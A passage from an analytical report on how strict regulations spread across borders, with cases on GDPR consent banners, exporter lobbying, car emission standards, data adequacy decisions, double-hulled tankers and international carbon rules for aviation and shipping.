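| All ten countries | 119 | 28% |
| Exactly three countries | 40 | 10% |
| Exactly two countries | 72 | 17% |
| No country | 97 | 23% |
| Any other number of countries | 92 | 22% |

Of the 72 sites that showed a banner in exactly two countries, 68 showed it in Germany and Spain. Brazil, India and South Korea also require consent in advance, but almost none of these sites asked for it there. Software that sorts visitors by country seems to be widely available. Nearly a quarter of all page visits triggered a request to a geolocation address belonging to OneTrust, which supplies consent banners.

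Yu and colleagues interpret the 119 sites that showed a banner everywhere as a "moderate Brussels effect". But they counted any visible notice about data collection as a banner, and such a notice need not block tracking. They tested 36 of the sites by hand and found that ignoring the banner, rather than accepting it, cut tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but only 21.1% in California. Some sites therefore appear to show the banner outside the EU without providing the same protection. Yu and colleagues conclude that EU law mostly acts as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU but does little for anyone else.

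Data from one month cannot show what the web would have looked like without the GDPR. If Peukert and colleagues are right that sites everywhere dropped some outside services in 2018, people outside the EU may have gained a little, though less than Europeans. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that their results show correlation, not causation. Google, one of the companies that dominate the tracking business, funded their research, and they declare no conflict of interest.

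They also conclude that a privacy law does little until a regulator enforces it. They rate enforcement as high in Germany and Spain. By March 2026, regulators across the EU had issued 833 fines, totalling about €3 billion, to companies for using data without a sufficient legal basis. Brazil modelled its law closely on the GDPR but has so far punished mostly data breaches. Far fewer of the 420 sites showed a banner there than in Germany or Spain. South Korea also requires consent, but of the 525 sites most popular there, about three quarters contacted a tracker and only 1.8% showed a banner.

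The claim is plausible, but this comparison cannot establish it. The enforcement ratings are the paper's own, and the only two countries rated high are in the EU, so anything else that sets the EU apart could produce the same pattern. Outside the EU, stronger enforcement did not go with less tracking. Australia and California, rated medium, had more tracking than Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa, rated low. Whether the law requires consent in advance probably explains more of that difference. Still, a company that shows its banner only in Germany and Spain is evidently responding to the risk of fines there.

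### Forty companies and an ambiguous question

The survey of 40 companies by Kullas and colleagues seems to be evidence against this, since over two thirds said that EU product rules apply to what they sell outside the EU. But Kullas and colleagues do not say how they chose the companies, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

The survey partner was wvib Schwarzwald AG, an association of about 1,060 manufacturers in south-west Germany that employs one of the paper's three authors. Manufacturers have an interest in showing that EU rules are expensive, and the paper recommends that the EU regulate products with more restraint. This is no reason to disbelieve the answers, but companies that resent the rules may have been more willing to reply.

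A bigger problem is that the question didn't separate legal obligation from commercial choice. The companies had to say whether their products must comply with EU requirements in other countries "de jure or de facto". Forty-five per cent agreed completely and 27.5% partially. Some of them may sell one version everywhere because a second would cost too much. Others may simply be obeying a local law that matches the European one. The Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc led by Russia, has adopted 5,830 product standards identical to the EU's, according to research that Kullas and colleagues cite, and a German company that meets those standards there does so because it has to. Asked what spreads EU product rules, 70% of the companies pointed to the EU's influence on international technical standards, and 50% to the strictness of its rules.

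Fewer companies, 57.5%, said that EU rules on how goods are made apply at least partly to their production outside the EU. Fewer also thought that following these rules abroad would be a disadvantage on balance (42.5%, compared with 70% for product rules). The benefit companies rated most highly was that competitors would face more equal conditions.

On data protection, about 40% of the companies surveyed said they always or frequently had to follow EU rules when they manufactured outside the EU, and about 40% said they rarely or never did. The first figure probably overstates how far the rules spread voluntarily, because the GDPR binds a business established in the EU even when it processes data elsewhere.

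## How exporters press their own governments for stricter rules

A company can withdraw protections it has promised voluntarily, as Airbnb did with some of its American users, but not those the law requires. How long protection abroad lasts therefore depends a good deal on the fourth step of the chain, in which exporters ask their own governments to adopt the strict rule. Firms seldom ask for more regulation, so this step needs explaining.

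### When a rule at home pays

Vogel described how a strict rule at home can give an exporter longer production runs and an advantage over rivals who sell only there. Both gains fit into the earlier calculation if the exporter's home country is the lax market. An exporter that has been making two versions can drop one and save F, the fixed cost of the second. The rule also raises its rivals' costs and prices, so the exporter gains a further amount, R, by charging more or taking some of their customers.

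A firm that already sells the strict version everywhere bears the extra cost at home, (d − v)q_L, whether or not the law changes. It wants the rule whenever R is positive. A firm that splits its product would have to give up the cheaper version at home, so it gains only if

F + R > (d − v)q_L

The hypothetical firm with 5 million sales in the lax market saved $45 million by splitting its product. It would support a home rule only if R exceeded that amount, or $9 for each unit it sells at home. The firm with 2 million sales, which sold one version everywhere, would support the rule for any gain. So firms that have taken the third step are the most likely to take the fourth, though a firm that splits its product may also do so if the rule hurts its rivals enough.

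R tends to shrink as rivals learn to comply. If rivals can meet the rule more cheaply than the exporter can, R is negative from the start, and the exporter may well lobby against the rule no matter how much it sells abroad.

Strict rules sometimes lead companies to pay a competitor that complies more easily. California requires carmakers to sell a minimum share of zero-emission vehicles, and those that fall short can buy credits from those that exceed it. The research group ICCT (2017) notes that these credits brought substantial profits to Tesla, which sells only zero-emission vehicles.

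### Baptists and bootleggers

An exporter that asks for a rule because it would hurt competitors will get little sympathy. It does better alongside campaigners who want the same rule for the sake of clean air. The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983, and Vogel later took up the term. The campaigners supply a public reason for the rule and the firm supplies evidence that industry can meet it, and they need not coordinate to do so.

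The preacher hopes people will stop drinking, while the bootlegger hopes they will keep drinking and buy from him. Similarly, an exporter wants a rule that it already meets and its rivals do not. It has no reason to want a stricter rule, which would make it redesign its product again. A coalition of exporters and campaigners may therefore raise a country's rules to the level of its main export market and then break up.

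Companies and environmentalists can also ally in the country with the strict rules. *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa 2013) cites work by the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre on American companies that sided with environmentalists because they feared competition from foreign firms that didn't have to follow American rules.

### German carmakers and the European Community

The standard example of exporters' influence is German carmakers' role in European exhaust limits. In 1970 the United States adopted limits that would cut exhaust emissions by 90%, although it postponed them until 1983. To meet them, carmakers fitted three-way catalytic converters, which break down carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. Germany exported many cars to the United States, so its manufacturers had to learn to build cars with these converters.

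In the 1980s, German voters worried about acid rain and wanted the European Community, the EU's predecessor, to set stricter limits on car emissions. Drawing on histories of the period, Perkins and Neumayer (2010) argue in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* that German carmakers' exports to the United States made their government much more willing to push for these limits. Limits close to the American ones would also give German firms an advantage over some European rivals, at least for a while.

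Saikawa reports that Germany and Britain, then Europe's large car exporters, had earlier proposed the American limits in the United Nations commission that set European standards at the time. France, which sold few cars in America, vetoed them.

By 1985 Britain had changed sides. In Parliament, the environment minister William Waldegrave argued for the lean-burn engine, which burns less fuel in more air (Hansard, 19 March 1985). He said such alternatives cut a new car's emissions almost as much as a three-way converter, at less than half the cost. *Europe Fights Over Exhaust Laws*, an article from the time, describes the government as backing the motor industry's case for looser limits. France and Italy opposed converters because of their cost, which weighed more heavily on the small cars common there, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *West Europe's road to emissions control is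 paved with confusion*.

The Community's governments compromised in March 1985 by setting limits according to engine size, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 25 March 1985). Cars above 2,000 cc might need three-way converters, while those between 1,400 and 2,000 cc could meet their limits with lean-burn engines and a simpler catalyst. Small cars would face somewhat tighter limits from 1990, and governments would agree on further cuts in 1987. West Germany also won permission to offer limited incentives for cleaner cars.

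The deal did little to raise the costs of French and Italian rivals, because it put the expensive technology on large cars. But it helped exporters make longer production runs. *The Change of European Passenger Cars*, a paper by the engineer Willenbockel on the introduction of unleaded petrol, notes that the Community accepted the 1983 American standards as an alternative to its own. A carmaker could therefore build a car to the American limits and sell it in the Community without redesigning it.

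However, converters need unleaded petrol, which most European filling stations did not sell. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mercedes leads Europe on emission controls* reported that Daimler-Benz therefore planned two versions of its models, one prepared for a converter and another for the rest of the Community that owners in West Germany could convert later. Even a company able to build the strict version could not sell it everywhere until governments and oil companies made unleaded petrol widely available.

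Small cars made up two thirds of the cars on the Community's roads, but they came under strict limits only after a second deal in June 1989. The deal required three-way converters and electronic fuel injection on all new small cars by the end of 1992, which the Los Angeles Times (1989) said would raise their price by about 7%. Britain, France and Italy had wanted to wait until 1993. The Dutch and West Germans got the earlier date, and the deal let all member states offer limited tax incentives to buyers of clean cars before the limits became compulsory.

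It is uncertain how much of this the exporters brought about. In the first Christian Science Monitor report, Daimler-Benz's head of engine development, Kurt Oblander, did not sound like a campaigner for the rule. He thought the company might need converters on its eight-cylinder models, and warned that the social impact in France and Italy would be "devastating". The historian Ballor, in *Liberal Environmentalism*, credits a wider group of carmakers, their associations and officials. Many European carmakers and their associations saw that common standards could bring economies of scale and more equal competition, while officials wanted a single European market for cars. In her account, the result fell between what the greenest governments wanted and what the protectors of national carmakers would accept.

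Public concern could also lead to strict limits without pressure from exporters. In 1989 the Netherlands pressed as hard for them as West Germany did, although its car industry was far smaller. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland adopted the American standards on their own, and Switzerland had hardly any carmakers to ask for them. The most plausible explanation is that acid rain created the demand for strict limits in West Germany, and the carmakers' experience in America weakened resistance to them.

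German carmakers did not favour strict rules in general, as a later dispute over carbon dioxide showed. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, the German government delayed a vote in 2013 on a limit of 95 grams per kilometre because it feared for the country's luxury carmakers. A later compromise put off full application from 2020 to 2021. Scientific American's *EU Agrees New Compromise on Car CO2 Limits* reported that it also gave more leeway to Daimler and BMW, whose cars emitted more than those of lighter makes such as Fiat. Unlike catalytic converters, which had been hardest on makers of small cars, a carbon dioxide limit was hardest on makers of large ones. R had become negative for the German companies, and this time their government resisted the stricter rule.

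### Car exports and emission standards in developing countries

One country's history cannot show how often exporters succeed, but Perkins and Neumayer looked for the pattern across the developing world in a 2012 journal article. They graded each country's 2008 legal limits for new petrol cars by the EU's "Euro" standards, which get stricter as the numbers rise. A country scored 0 if it had no limits or limits weaker than Euro 1, and 4 if it had reached Euro 4. Euro 1 allowed 0.97 grams of hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and Euro 4 only 0.18.

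For their main measure, they multiplied the value of each country's car and car part exports to each destination by a grade for how strict that destination's rules were, then added up the results. The grade could be as high as 5 for rich countries. A country that sold $2 billion of cars to a grade 4 market and $1 billion to a grade 1 market would score 9, while exports to a country without limits would add nothing. They used average exports from 2003 to 2007. They also measured the stock of foreign investment in each country's car industry, because a multinational that already builds cleaner cars elsewhere has much the same reason as an exporter to want a stricter rule.

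Countries with more exports to strict markets had stricter standards, and so did those with more foreign investment in their car industry. These results come from an ordered logit, a statistical method for outcomes that can be ranked but have no fixed distance between them. The first calculation covered 147 countries and controlled for income per head. The second also controlled for the number of cars on the road, which was known for only 112 countries, and produced the figures usually quoted. An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much countries differ) in the export measure went with 90.2% higher odds of a standard one step stricter. The same increase in foreign investment went with 44.7% higher odds.

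Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 90.2% higher odds do not mean a 90.2% higher probability. A country with a 50% chance of having at least Euro 2 has odds of 1. Raising them to 1.902 gives a probability of 1.902/2.902, or about 66%. The change in probability depends on the starting point:

| Chance of at least Euro 2 beforehand | With one standard deviation more of the export measure | With one standard deviation more foreign investment |
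|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 14% |
| 50% | 66% | 59% |
| 90% | 94% | 93% |

The direction of the export result is more certain than its exact size. In the October 2010 version of the article, the coefficient in the table gives the 90.2% figure only if one standard deviation is about 12 units, which seems too large for the measure's stated scale. The mistake may be only in the description of the scale.

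The foreign investment result is weaker. Unlike the export result, it stops being statistically significant once the calculation includes a country's general openness to trade and investment.

### Whether exports caused the stricter rules

Comparing countries in a single year can mislead, since car exporters differ from other countries in many ways. Perkins and Neumayer therefore also followed up to 151 countries from 1993 to 2008 and compared each with itself over time. This removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, such as geography or a colonial past. They also allowed for changes that affected all countries in the same year. The export measure remained significant in every version of this test. Foreign investment did not, but they give that result little weight because they had filled many gaps in the investment data with zeros.

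Another difficulty is that a standard in force in 2008 may be older than the exports that are supposed to explain it. China, for instance, adopted its first comprehensive limits in 2000. Saikawa also found that after richer developing countries adopted standards, their car exports rose more if the importing country had standards too. Strict rules may therefore lead to exports as well as the other way round. The comparison over time reduces this problem because it relates each year's standards to the previous year's exports, and the result holds after accounting for the country's earlier standard. But it cannot rule out that a maturing car industry brings both more exports and better regulation.

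Imitation would produce much the same pattern. Perkins and Neumayer acknowledge that governments may take cues from the countries that buy their exports, or tighten limits as industrial policy to make their carmakers more competitive. Most developing countries that adopted such limits copied the EU's, which any government could use as a template. General openness to trade made no significant difference to standards in their calculations, which counts somewhat against the idea that well-connected countries simply copy more. But a government could still copy the main buyers of its cars without any carmaker asking it to, and the data on exports and standards don't cover lobbying.

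Petrol quality also complicates the mechanism. Advanced engines and converters need cleaner fuel, and refiners mostly upgrade when governments make them. So an exporter may want a stricter law partly because it can't sell its cleaner cars at home without one. In that case, the fourth step of the chain comes before the third. But if refiners resist, a government may refuse the rule even if every carmaker wants it. Perkins and Neumayer discuss fuel but leave it out of their calculations.

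The grades also describe the law on paper, so a country with Euro 3 limits and no testing gets the same grade as one with the same limits that tests its cars. Even in the EU, carmakers' influence extends to testing. In October 2015 member states, especially Germany, France and Britain, weakened a proposal on nitrogen oxide tests to protect the industry, according to the motoring federation FIA Region I's *Citizens lose when the EU agrees to weak NOx emissions limits* (2015).

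Perkins and Neumayer chose cars because they expected the effect to be especially strong there. Exhaust limits are product standards, cars are heavily traded, and manufacturers save a lot by making long runs of the same parts. Because the case is so favourable, their result shows that the effect can happen, but not that it is common, and they warn against extending it to other products or to rules on factories. They also don't expect the effect to produce a single world standard. Carmakers often design a model for a group of countries with similar incomes, so standards may rise only towards the strictest in the group.

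Evidence from other fields is mixed. Perkins and Neumayer cite one case in which India banned chemicals after Germany, the leading buyer of its leather goods, restricted them. But several studies of environmental policy in 24 mostly European countries found that trade had little or no effect. Perkins and Neumayer object that such studies counted all trade instead of separating out exports to strict countries. Holzinger and Sommerer, in *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?*, also studied 24 countries, from 1970 to 2005. They found that standards rose and that governments sought international harmonisation when competition threatened. Governments that agree on common rules to limit competition can raise standards without pressure from exporters.

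### Who asked for China's standards

Saikawa tested the lobbying explanation differently, using yearly data from 1980 to 2000 on when each of 129 countries first adopted limits comparable to Euro 1 or the early American and Japanese ones. Adoption was rare, at about 1% of the cases in her data. Countries that sent a larger share of their car exports to places with such limits were more likely to adopt them the next year. Her estimate implies that a country sending all its car exports to such places had about six times the odds of adopting the limits as a country sending none. That would raise a yearly chance of 1% to nearly 6%.

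She also allowed for imitation and learning, which the other study did not measure directly. Both seemed to matter, since countries were more likely to adopt limits as more of the world did so and if they belonged to more international environmental organisations. Foreign aid and her proxy for pollution from cars made no significant difference. Export pressure remained significant alongside all of these in both rich and developing countries, which makes imitation less convincing as the whole explanation.

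Saikawa argues that pressure comes from competing exporters as well as from customers. A firm with few export markets may fit cleaner technology to stand out, then ask its own government for a rule. She tests this with a measure that is low when a country has few export markets and a small share of each, and countries with low scores were more likely to adopt limits. But any small exporter scores low, whether or not it feels threatened by competitors.

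Saikawa reports that by 2009, 67 countries had adopted limits of this kind, 36 of them developing countries, and that none had ever repealed them. For China, she has evidence that trade figures can't provide, from interviews in 2008 and 2009 with 41 people there, including 18 managers in the car industry. They told her that firms with the technology had lobbied for the European standards, while other domestic firms had strongly opposed them. The central government wanted cleaner air and a stronger car industry, and it adopted the standards once it was sure that they would not harm the industry.

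But exporting was probably not China's main reason. Until the early 1990s it made cars almost entirely for its own market. Saikawa and Urpelainen argue in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer* that the usual account, in which rules pass from importing to exporting countries, cannot explain why China acted when its local manufacturers could not compete abroad. They suggest that a developing country with substantial foreign investment in an industry can use strict standards to obtain foreign technology. In China, foreign carmakers had to work through joint ventures of which they could own at most half, so a rule that made them use better engines would also bring those engines to their Chinese partners.

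This fits the link Perkins and Neumayer found between foreign investment and stricter standards, but it adds a separate motive for the government. Foreign firms may lobby for a rule that handicaps local rivals, and the government may accept it in the hope that those rivals will catch up.

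## How one jurisdiction's rule enters other laws and treaties

China's government wanted the European limits for its own purposes and could copy an existing text. Other governments may need more persuading. A strict jurisdiction can offer them easier access to its market if they pass a similar law. It can also act alone first and then propose a treaty, so that other governments negotiate knowing what they face if the talks fail. Copying, conditional market access and treaties preserve different amounts of the original rule.

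### Access in return for a similar law

The GDPR restricts exports of personal data. A company can send data about its European customers abroad freely only if the European Commission, the EU's executive, has decided that the destination protects the data adequately. Otherwise it usually has to sign Commission-approved contract clauses and check that local law will not override them. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "adequate" protection as protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. By the end of 2025 the Commission had recognised 15 countries and territories as adequate, some of them only for certain companies.

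Japan obtained its adequacy decision in January 2019. Its privacy law of 2003 had left supervision to individual ministries, but a 2015 amendment set up an independent regulator and gave extra protection to sensitive data. The European Commission still found gaps, so the Japanese regulator issued binding Supplementary Rules for data from the EU. For example, companies had to treat information about sexual orientation and trade union membership as sensitive. They also had to let people see and correct data due for deletion within six months, which Japanese law did not require. The government gave written assurances about access by the police and intelligence services. In return, data could flow freely from the EU to Japan. Japan recognised the EU's protection on the same day, so data could also flow freely the other way.

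The Supplementary Rules did not cover data collected in Japan, so a Japanese company could give a customer in Lyon a right that it denied to one in Osaka. Japan kept separate rules for European data, much as American beef producers separated their cattle. An amendment in force since April 2022 closed part of the gap by abolishing the six-month exception for everyone. Japan reviews its privacy law every three years anyway, so the EU may deserve only some of the credit. But companies that already followed the stricter procedure for European data had less reason to resist the change.

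The United States conceded less. The Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for transatlantic data transfers, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could access the data. An executive order of October 2022 limited their surveillance and gave foreigners a way to complain, and the Commission approved a third arrangement in July 2023. Congress did not pass a general privacy law in return. The EU asks for protection for data from Europe, which a government can grant without changing much for its own citizens. Companies in countries without an adequacy decision can also use contracts to transfer data, which limits the pressure on their governments.

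Trade agreements can reach further into domestic law. Ukraine's 2014 association agreement with the EU lists EU laws that Ukraine must adopt in return for gradual access to the European market. Those laws then apply to what Ukrainians buy as well as what they export. But Ukraine also hopes to join the EU, and few other countries would accept such a list. Under its trade agreement with the EU, applied since 2011, South Korea admits cars built to the United Nations standards that European manufacturers use. This helped European exporters without requiring Korean carmakers to change anything. The EU's carbon border charge uses a price instead, and credits importers for carbon costs already paid abroad.

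### Copying a ready text

Many more countries have European-style privacy laws than have adequacy decisions. In his most recent count, in early 2025, Greenleaf found 172 countries with a data privacy law. He had counted 120 in early 2017, so about 70% of them already had some kind of law before the GDPR took effect. The total therefore can't measure the GDPR's influence, although some of these countries have since rewritten their laws to follow it.

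Data protection laws outside Europe already resembled European law before the GDPR. In 2012 Greenleaf examined 33 of them for ten features that distinguished the EU's 1995 data protection directive from looser international guidelines, and found an average of seven. More recent laws borrow selectively from the GDPR. Brazil's 2018 law closely follows the GDPR but caps fines at 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, up to 50 million reais per violation, while the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue. India's 2023 act omits the GDPR's right to move personal data to another company and lets the government exempt its own agencies.

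Critics of copying foreign laws argue that a law written for one country may not work in another. In a 2003 study of 49 countries, the economists Daniel Berkowitz and Jean-François Richard and the legal scholar Katharina Pistor found that legal institutions worked less well where a country had imported its law without adapting it or already knowing its principles. The legal tradition the law came from mattered less. The GDPR assumes a well-staffed regulator and courts that can interpret phrases like "legitimate interests". A government without these can pass the text quickly and then never enforce it. Brazil's data protection regulator imposed its first fine, of 14,400 reais (about $3,000), in July 2023, nearly three years after the law took effect.

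The legal historian Alan Watson answered that borrowing has always been the most common source of legal change, and that borrowed rules often work in societies quite unlike the ones that wrote them. A law that has gone unenforced may also become useful later. In July 2024 the same Brazilian regulator ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI models. It let Meta resume in August, after the company agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. The regulator could not have done this without a law, however little anyone had enforced it before. Both sides have a point, but the number of copied laws is a poor measure of how much protection people have.

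### How acting alone changes a negotiation

A treaty binds many countries to the same text, but each country has to prefer it to having no agreement. A unilateral rule can change how both governments and firms compare those two options.

Suppose that meeting a strict standard on all its routes would cost a shipping firm C, and that a share s of this cost falls on routes to the strict market. Before anyone has such a rule, a treaty would cost the firm C and failed talks would cost it nothing, so it opposes the treaty. Once the strict market acts alone, failed talks cost the firm sC + P, where P is the expense of working under different rules on different routes. The treaty is then the cheaper outcome if

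(1 − s)C < P

With C at $100 million and s at 30%, the treaty adds $70 million to what the firm must spend anyway. The firm may still oppose the treaty, but has less to lose than before. If the treaty also hurts the firm's rivals, the firm may even campaign for it.

The firm might gain even more from a weak treaty if the strict market gives up its own rule in exchange. It would then benefit from any treaty that costs it less than sC + P, such as one costing $29 million, even if P were zero. But if the strict market keeps its rule, a weak treaty saves the firm nothing on the strict routes and leaves it with two standards to meet. A jurisdiction that wants a treaty as strict as its own law should therefore not offer to suspend that law. It must also be able to withstand retaliation, because other governments will not accept a strict treaty if they expect the jurisdiction to back down.

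### Double hulls

A double-hulled oil tanker has a second skin inside the first, which makes a collision or grounding less likely to break open the cargo tanks. The US Oil Pollution Act of August 1990 required double hulls on large new tankers and set dates for excluding single-hulled ones from American waters. Most earlier American tanker law had developed through the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. This time the United States "acted unilaterally", according to the National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), an assessment Congress requested in the act. The country accounted for about 30% of the world's seaborne oil movements.

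Market forces alone might not have spread the rule, because owners can assign tankers to different routes. A double-hulled tanker cost an estimated 9 to 17% more to build and 5 to 13% more to operate and maintain. The National Research Council noted that the act would gradually bar single-hulled ships from American trade without necessarily forcing them out of trade elsewhere. An owner could send double-hulled ships to Texas and single-hulled ones to Rotterdam. Other governments therefore had a reason to want a common rule, because they could expect to receive the ships that America turned away. The European Commission made this argument in 2000, when it proposed to retire single-hulled tankers faster.

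In November 1990 the United States proposed an international double-hull requirement to the IMO's environment committee. The committee adopted one on 6 March 1992, as an amendment to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. The MARPOL rules differed from the US ones, as a comparison from the National Academies Press shows.

| | US Oil Pollution Act, 1990 | IMO rules, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Large new tankers (over 5,000 tons) | Double hull | Double hull or an equivalent design |
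| Date of building contract | After 30 June 1990 | From 6 July 1993 |
| Smaller new tankers | Double containment | Double bottom or sides, from 600 tons |
| Large single-hulled tankers already in service | Phased out of US waters from 1995 | Extra protection at 25 years, double hull at 30 |

(The American law measured ships in gross tons, which reflect a ship's volume, and the IMO in deadweight tons, which measure what it can carry.)

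The main dispute was over the words "or an equivalent design". Other governments wanted to permit the mid-deck tanker, in which water entering a damaged tank pushes the oil into other tanks. The United States denied that this design protected the sea equally well and reserved its position. The Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO GROUP APPROVES ENHANCED DESIGN RULES FOR TANKERS* (1992) reported that no other country did so. Intertanko, an association of independent tanker owners, had argued for two years against settling on a single design, and declared itself "very satisfied".

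This left the treaty slightly looser than the American law on new ships. But the United States kept its own rule, so anyone who bought a mid-deck tanker could not have used it in American ports. By 1998, according to the National Research Council, the double hull was the industry standard.

The treaty was in some ways stricter than the American law on old ships. The American delegation complained that the treaty's timetable was more severe for certain sizes of ship. Until 2015, the American law let single-hulled tankers unload at an offshore port or into smaller vessels at sea. The National Research Council found that this exemption, together with a method of loading that lowered the risk of a spill, "virtually nullified" the American age limit for many of the largest tankers. The treaty made such ships convert or retire at 30 years, wherever they sailed.

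The IMO's procedure also helped, because a MARPOL amendment takes effect automatically unless countries with half the world's tanker fleet object. Cost was a smaller obstacle than the price of a single ship suggests. The National Research Council estimated that replacing the world's single-hulled trading fleet with double-hulled ships and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion extra, or roughly 10 cents per barrel carried.

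Governments kept tightening the rule after 1992. According to the IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, they adopted a faster phase-out in April 2001, following the wreck of the Erika off France in 1999. In December 2003 they sped it up again and agreed to ban most single-hulled tankers from carrying heavy oil. Two months earlier, after the Prestige sank off Spain, the EU had banned single-hulled tankers from carrying heavy oil to or from its ports. The United States did not join in these changes. According to MarineLink, it declared in 2002 that the faster timetable would need its specific approval, and it kept the 1990 act as the standard for its own waters.

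The common double-hull standard did not guarantee well-designed ships. More than half of the smaller double-hulled tankers in service (those under 160,000 deadweight tons) had tanks that ran the full width of the ship. The National Research Council projected that these would spill about twice as much oil on average as double-hulled tankers with divided tanks. It regretted that the United States had led on the requirement but not on the technical guidelines.

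### How much credit the Exxon Valdez deserves

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been considering bills on oil-spill liability since the mid-1970s but had not passed one. Within eight months of the spill, the House of Representatives approved its version of the Oil Pollution Act by 375 votes to 5, according to a timeline by NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency. The National Research Council calls the act "in large part a response" to public concern over the spill.

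This disaster alone was not quite enough to get the bill passed. In June 1990, the Texas Observer (1990) reported that the bill was stuck over double hulls, which oil interests opposed, and over whether it should displace stricter state liability laws. At the time, a burning tanker, the Mega Borg, was leaking oil off Galveston. According to NOAA, further accidents spilled 8 million gallons along American coasts between the summers of 1989 and 1990. Congress passed the act unanimously in August 1990.

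The Exxon Valdez spill was the main reason for the American law and its timing, but it had less to do with the treaty. The United States had been pressing the IMO for better tanker design since the late 1960s and had obtained separate ballast tanks, placed to protect the cargo. In 1978 the Amoco Cadiz spilled about six times as much oil off Brittany as the Exxon Valdez later did in Alaska, but no double-hull rule followed. By November 1990, however, the United States, with 30% of the traffic, had already set the design new tankers needed to enter its ports. The Alaskan spill alarmed voters elsewhere too, so nobody can exactly separate its effect on the treaty from that of the American law. But without the law, the IMO would probably have acted later or asked for less.

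### Foreign airlines in the EU's carbon market

The EU tried a similar approach with aviation when it was no longer willing to wait for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the IMO's counterpart for air travel. From January 2012, foreign airlines that used EU airports had to join the EU's emissions trading scheme, though they received most of their permits free. The cap was 97% of average 2004–2006 emissions in the first year and 95% of that average afterwards. The law allowed exemptions for flights from countries with equivalent measures. American airlines challenged the scheme in court and lost in December 2011.

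The airlines' governments resisted the scheme more effectively. China forbade its airlines to take part, and Airbus said Beijing was holding up orders for its aircraft. The US Congress passed a law that allowed the transport secretary to prohibit American airlines from complying. In November 2012 the Commission proposed suspending the scheme for flights to and from countries outside Europe, to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure. President Obama still signed the law two weeks later. The EU meant the suspension to be temporary, but extended it in 2014, 2017 and 2023.

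In October 2016 ICAO adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA), with participation voluntary until 2027. Airlines buy credits for reductions made elsewhere, but only to cover growth in the industry's emissions above a baseline, which since 2024 has been 85% of the 2019 level. The scheme does not cap emissions. From 2021 to 2023 airlines owed nothing, because traffic had not recovered from the pandemic and emissions stayed below the baseline.

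CORSIA might not exist without the EU's attempt to charge for long-haul flights. Governments had discussed aviation emissions in ICAO since the 1990s with little result, but they committed to a global scheme within a year of the EU suspending the charge. However, once the EU had suspended it in the hope of an agreement, other governments and their airlines no longer needed a strict agreement to escape the European rule. They benefited from any agreement that kept the suspension in place and cost less than the EU's scheme.

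### The IMO's shipping-emissions framework

The EU later extended its carbon market to shipping. Since 2024 it has covered all emissions from voyages between EU ports and half of those from voyages between an EU port and one elsewhere. A separate EU law has limited the emissions intensity of ships' fuel since 2025. Shipping companies could therefore compare any global rule with a regional one when the IMO's members negotiated the Net-Zero Framework. The members approved it in April 2025, by 63 votes to 16.

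According to the IMO (2025), the framework combined a global fuel standard with a price on emissions. It set two targets, one stricter than the other, for how much greenhouse gas a ship's fuel could cause per unit of energy, and both would tighten from 2028 to 2035. A ship that missed either target would have to buy "remedial units", at a higher price if it missed both. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

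After approving the text in April, the members met again in October 2025 to decide whether to adopt it. Before the meeting, the American secretaries of state and transportation threatened supporters with sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions for ships' crews. They called the framework a "European-led neocolonial export of global climate regulations" (The Maritime Executive, *Rubio and Duffy Threaten IMO Member States Ahead of Climate Vote*, 2025). Saudi Arabia reportedly proposed an adjournment (World Ports, *IMO*, 2025). The ship inspection company Bureau Veritas recorded that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, putting off the decision for a year. The April majority had plainly gone, although postponing the text is a different question from approving it.

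In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework. The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and other oil producers among the framework's critics. The text survived the spring meeting unchanged. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) cites a University College London summary saying that most of the governments that spoke at a working group in November still supported the framework's main design. But the group could not agree on a text, and the IMO then cancelled the day it had reserved for an adoption vote.

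The environment committee instead approved a weaker outline as the basis for further talks in December 2026. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that a single target path would replace the two levels and later split into two. The outline sets neither the date of the split nor the targets. Companies that miss their target could invest in projects to decarbonise shipping, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Ships would not have to comply before 2030.

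Negotiations resume in April 2027. The IMO's secretary-general explained in Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026) that substantive changes to the text must circulate for six months before adoption. The original framework could still be adopted unchanged, but this looks increasingly unlikely, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (2026). As of December 2026, ships face no global minimum standard for greenhouse gas emissions like the one IMO members approved in 2025, and the standard under discussion is weaker.

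Industry support did not prevent this. Before the December meeting, 107 shipping organisations urged governments to agree on a workable global framework, and Schuler reports that the industry fears a patchwork of regional and national rules. P in the calculation above is large for these companies. But only governments vote at the IMO, and they also had American tariffs to consider.

Cleaner fuel is also a far bigger expense than a second hull. Sustainable methanol cost $48.47 per gigajoule in Singapore in October 2026, compared with $22.78 for conventional fuel oil, according to the Cyprus Mail. Oil-exporting countries would also lose sales however the rule is designed, because the framework is meant to make ships burn less oil.

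### When the common floor matches the unilateral rule

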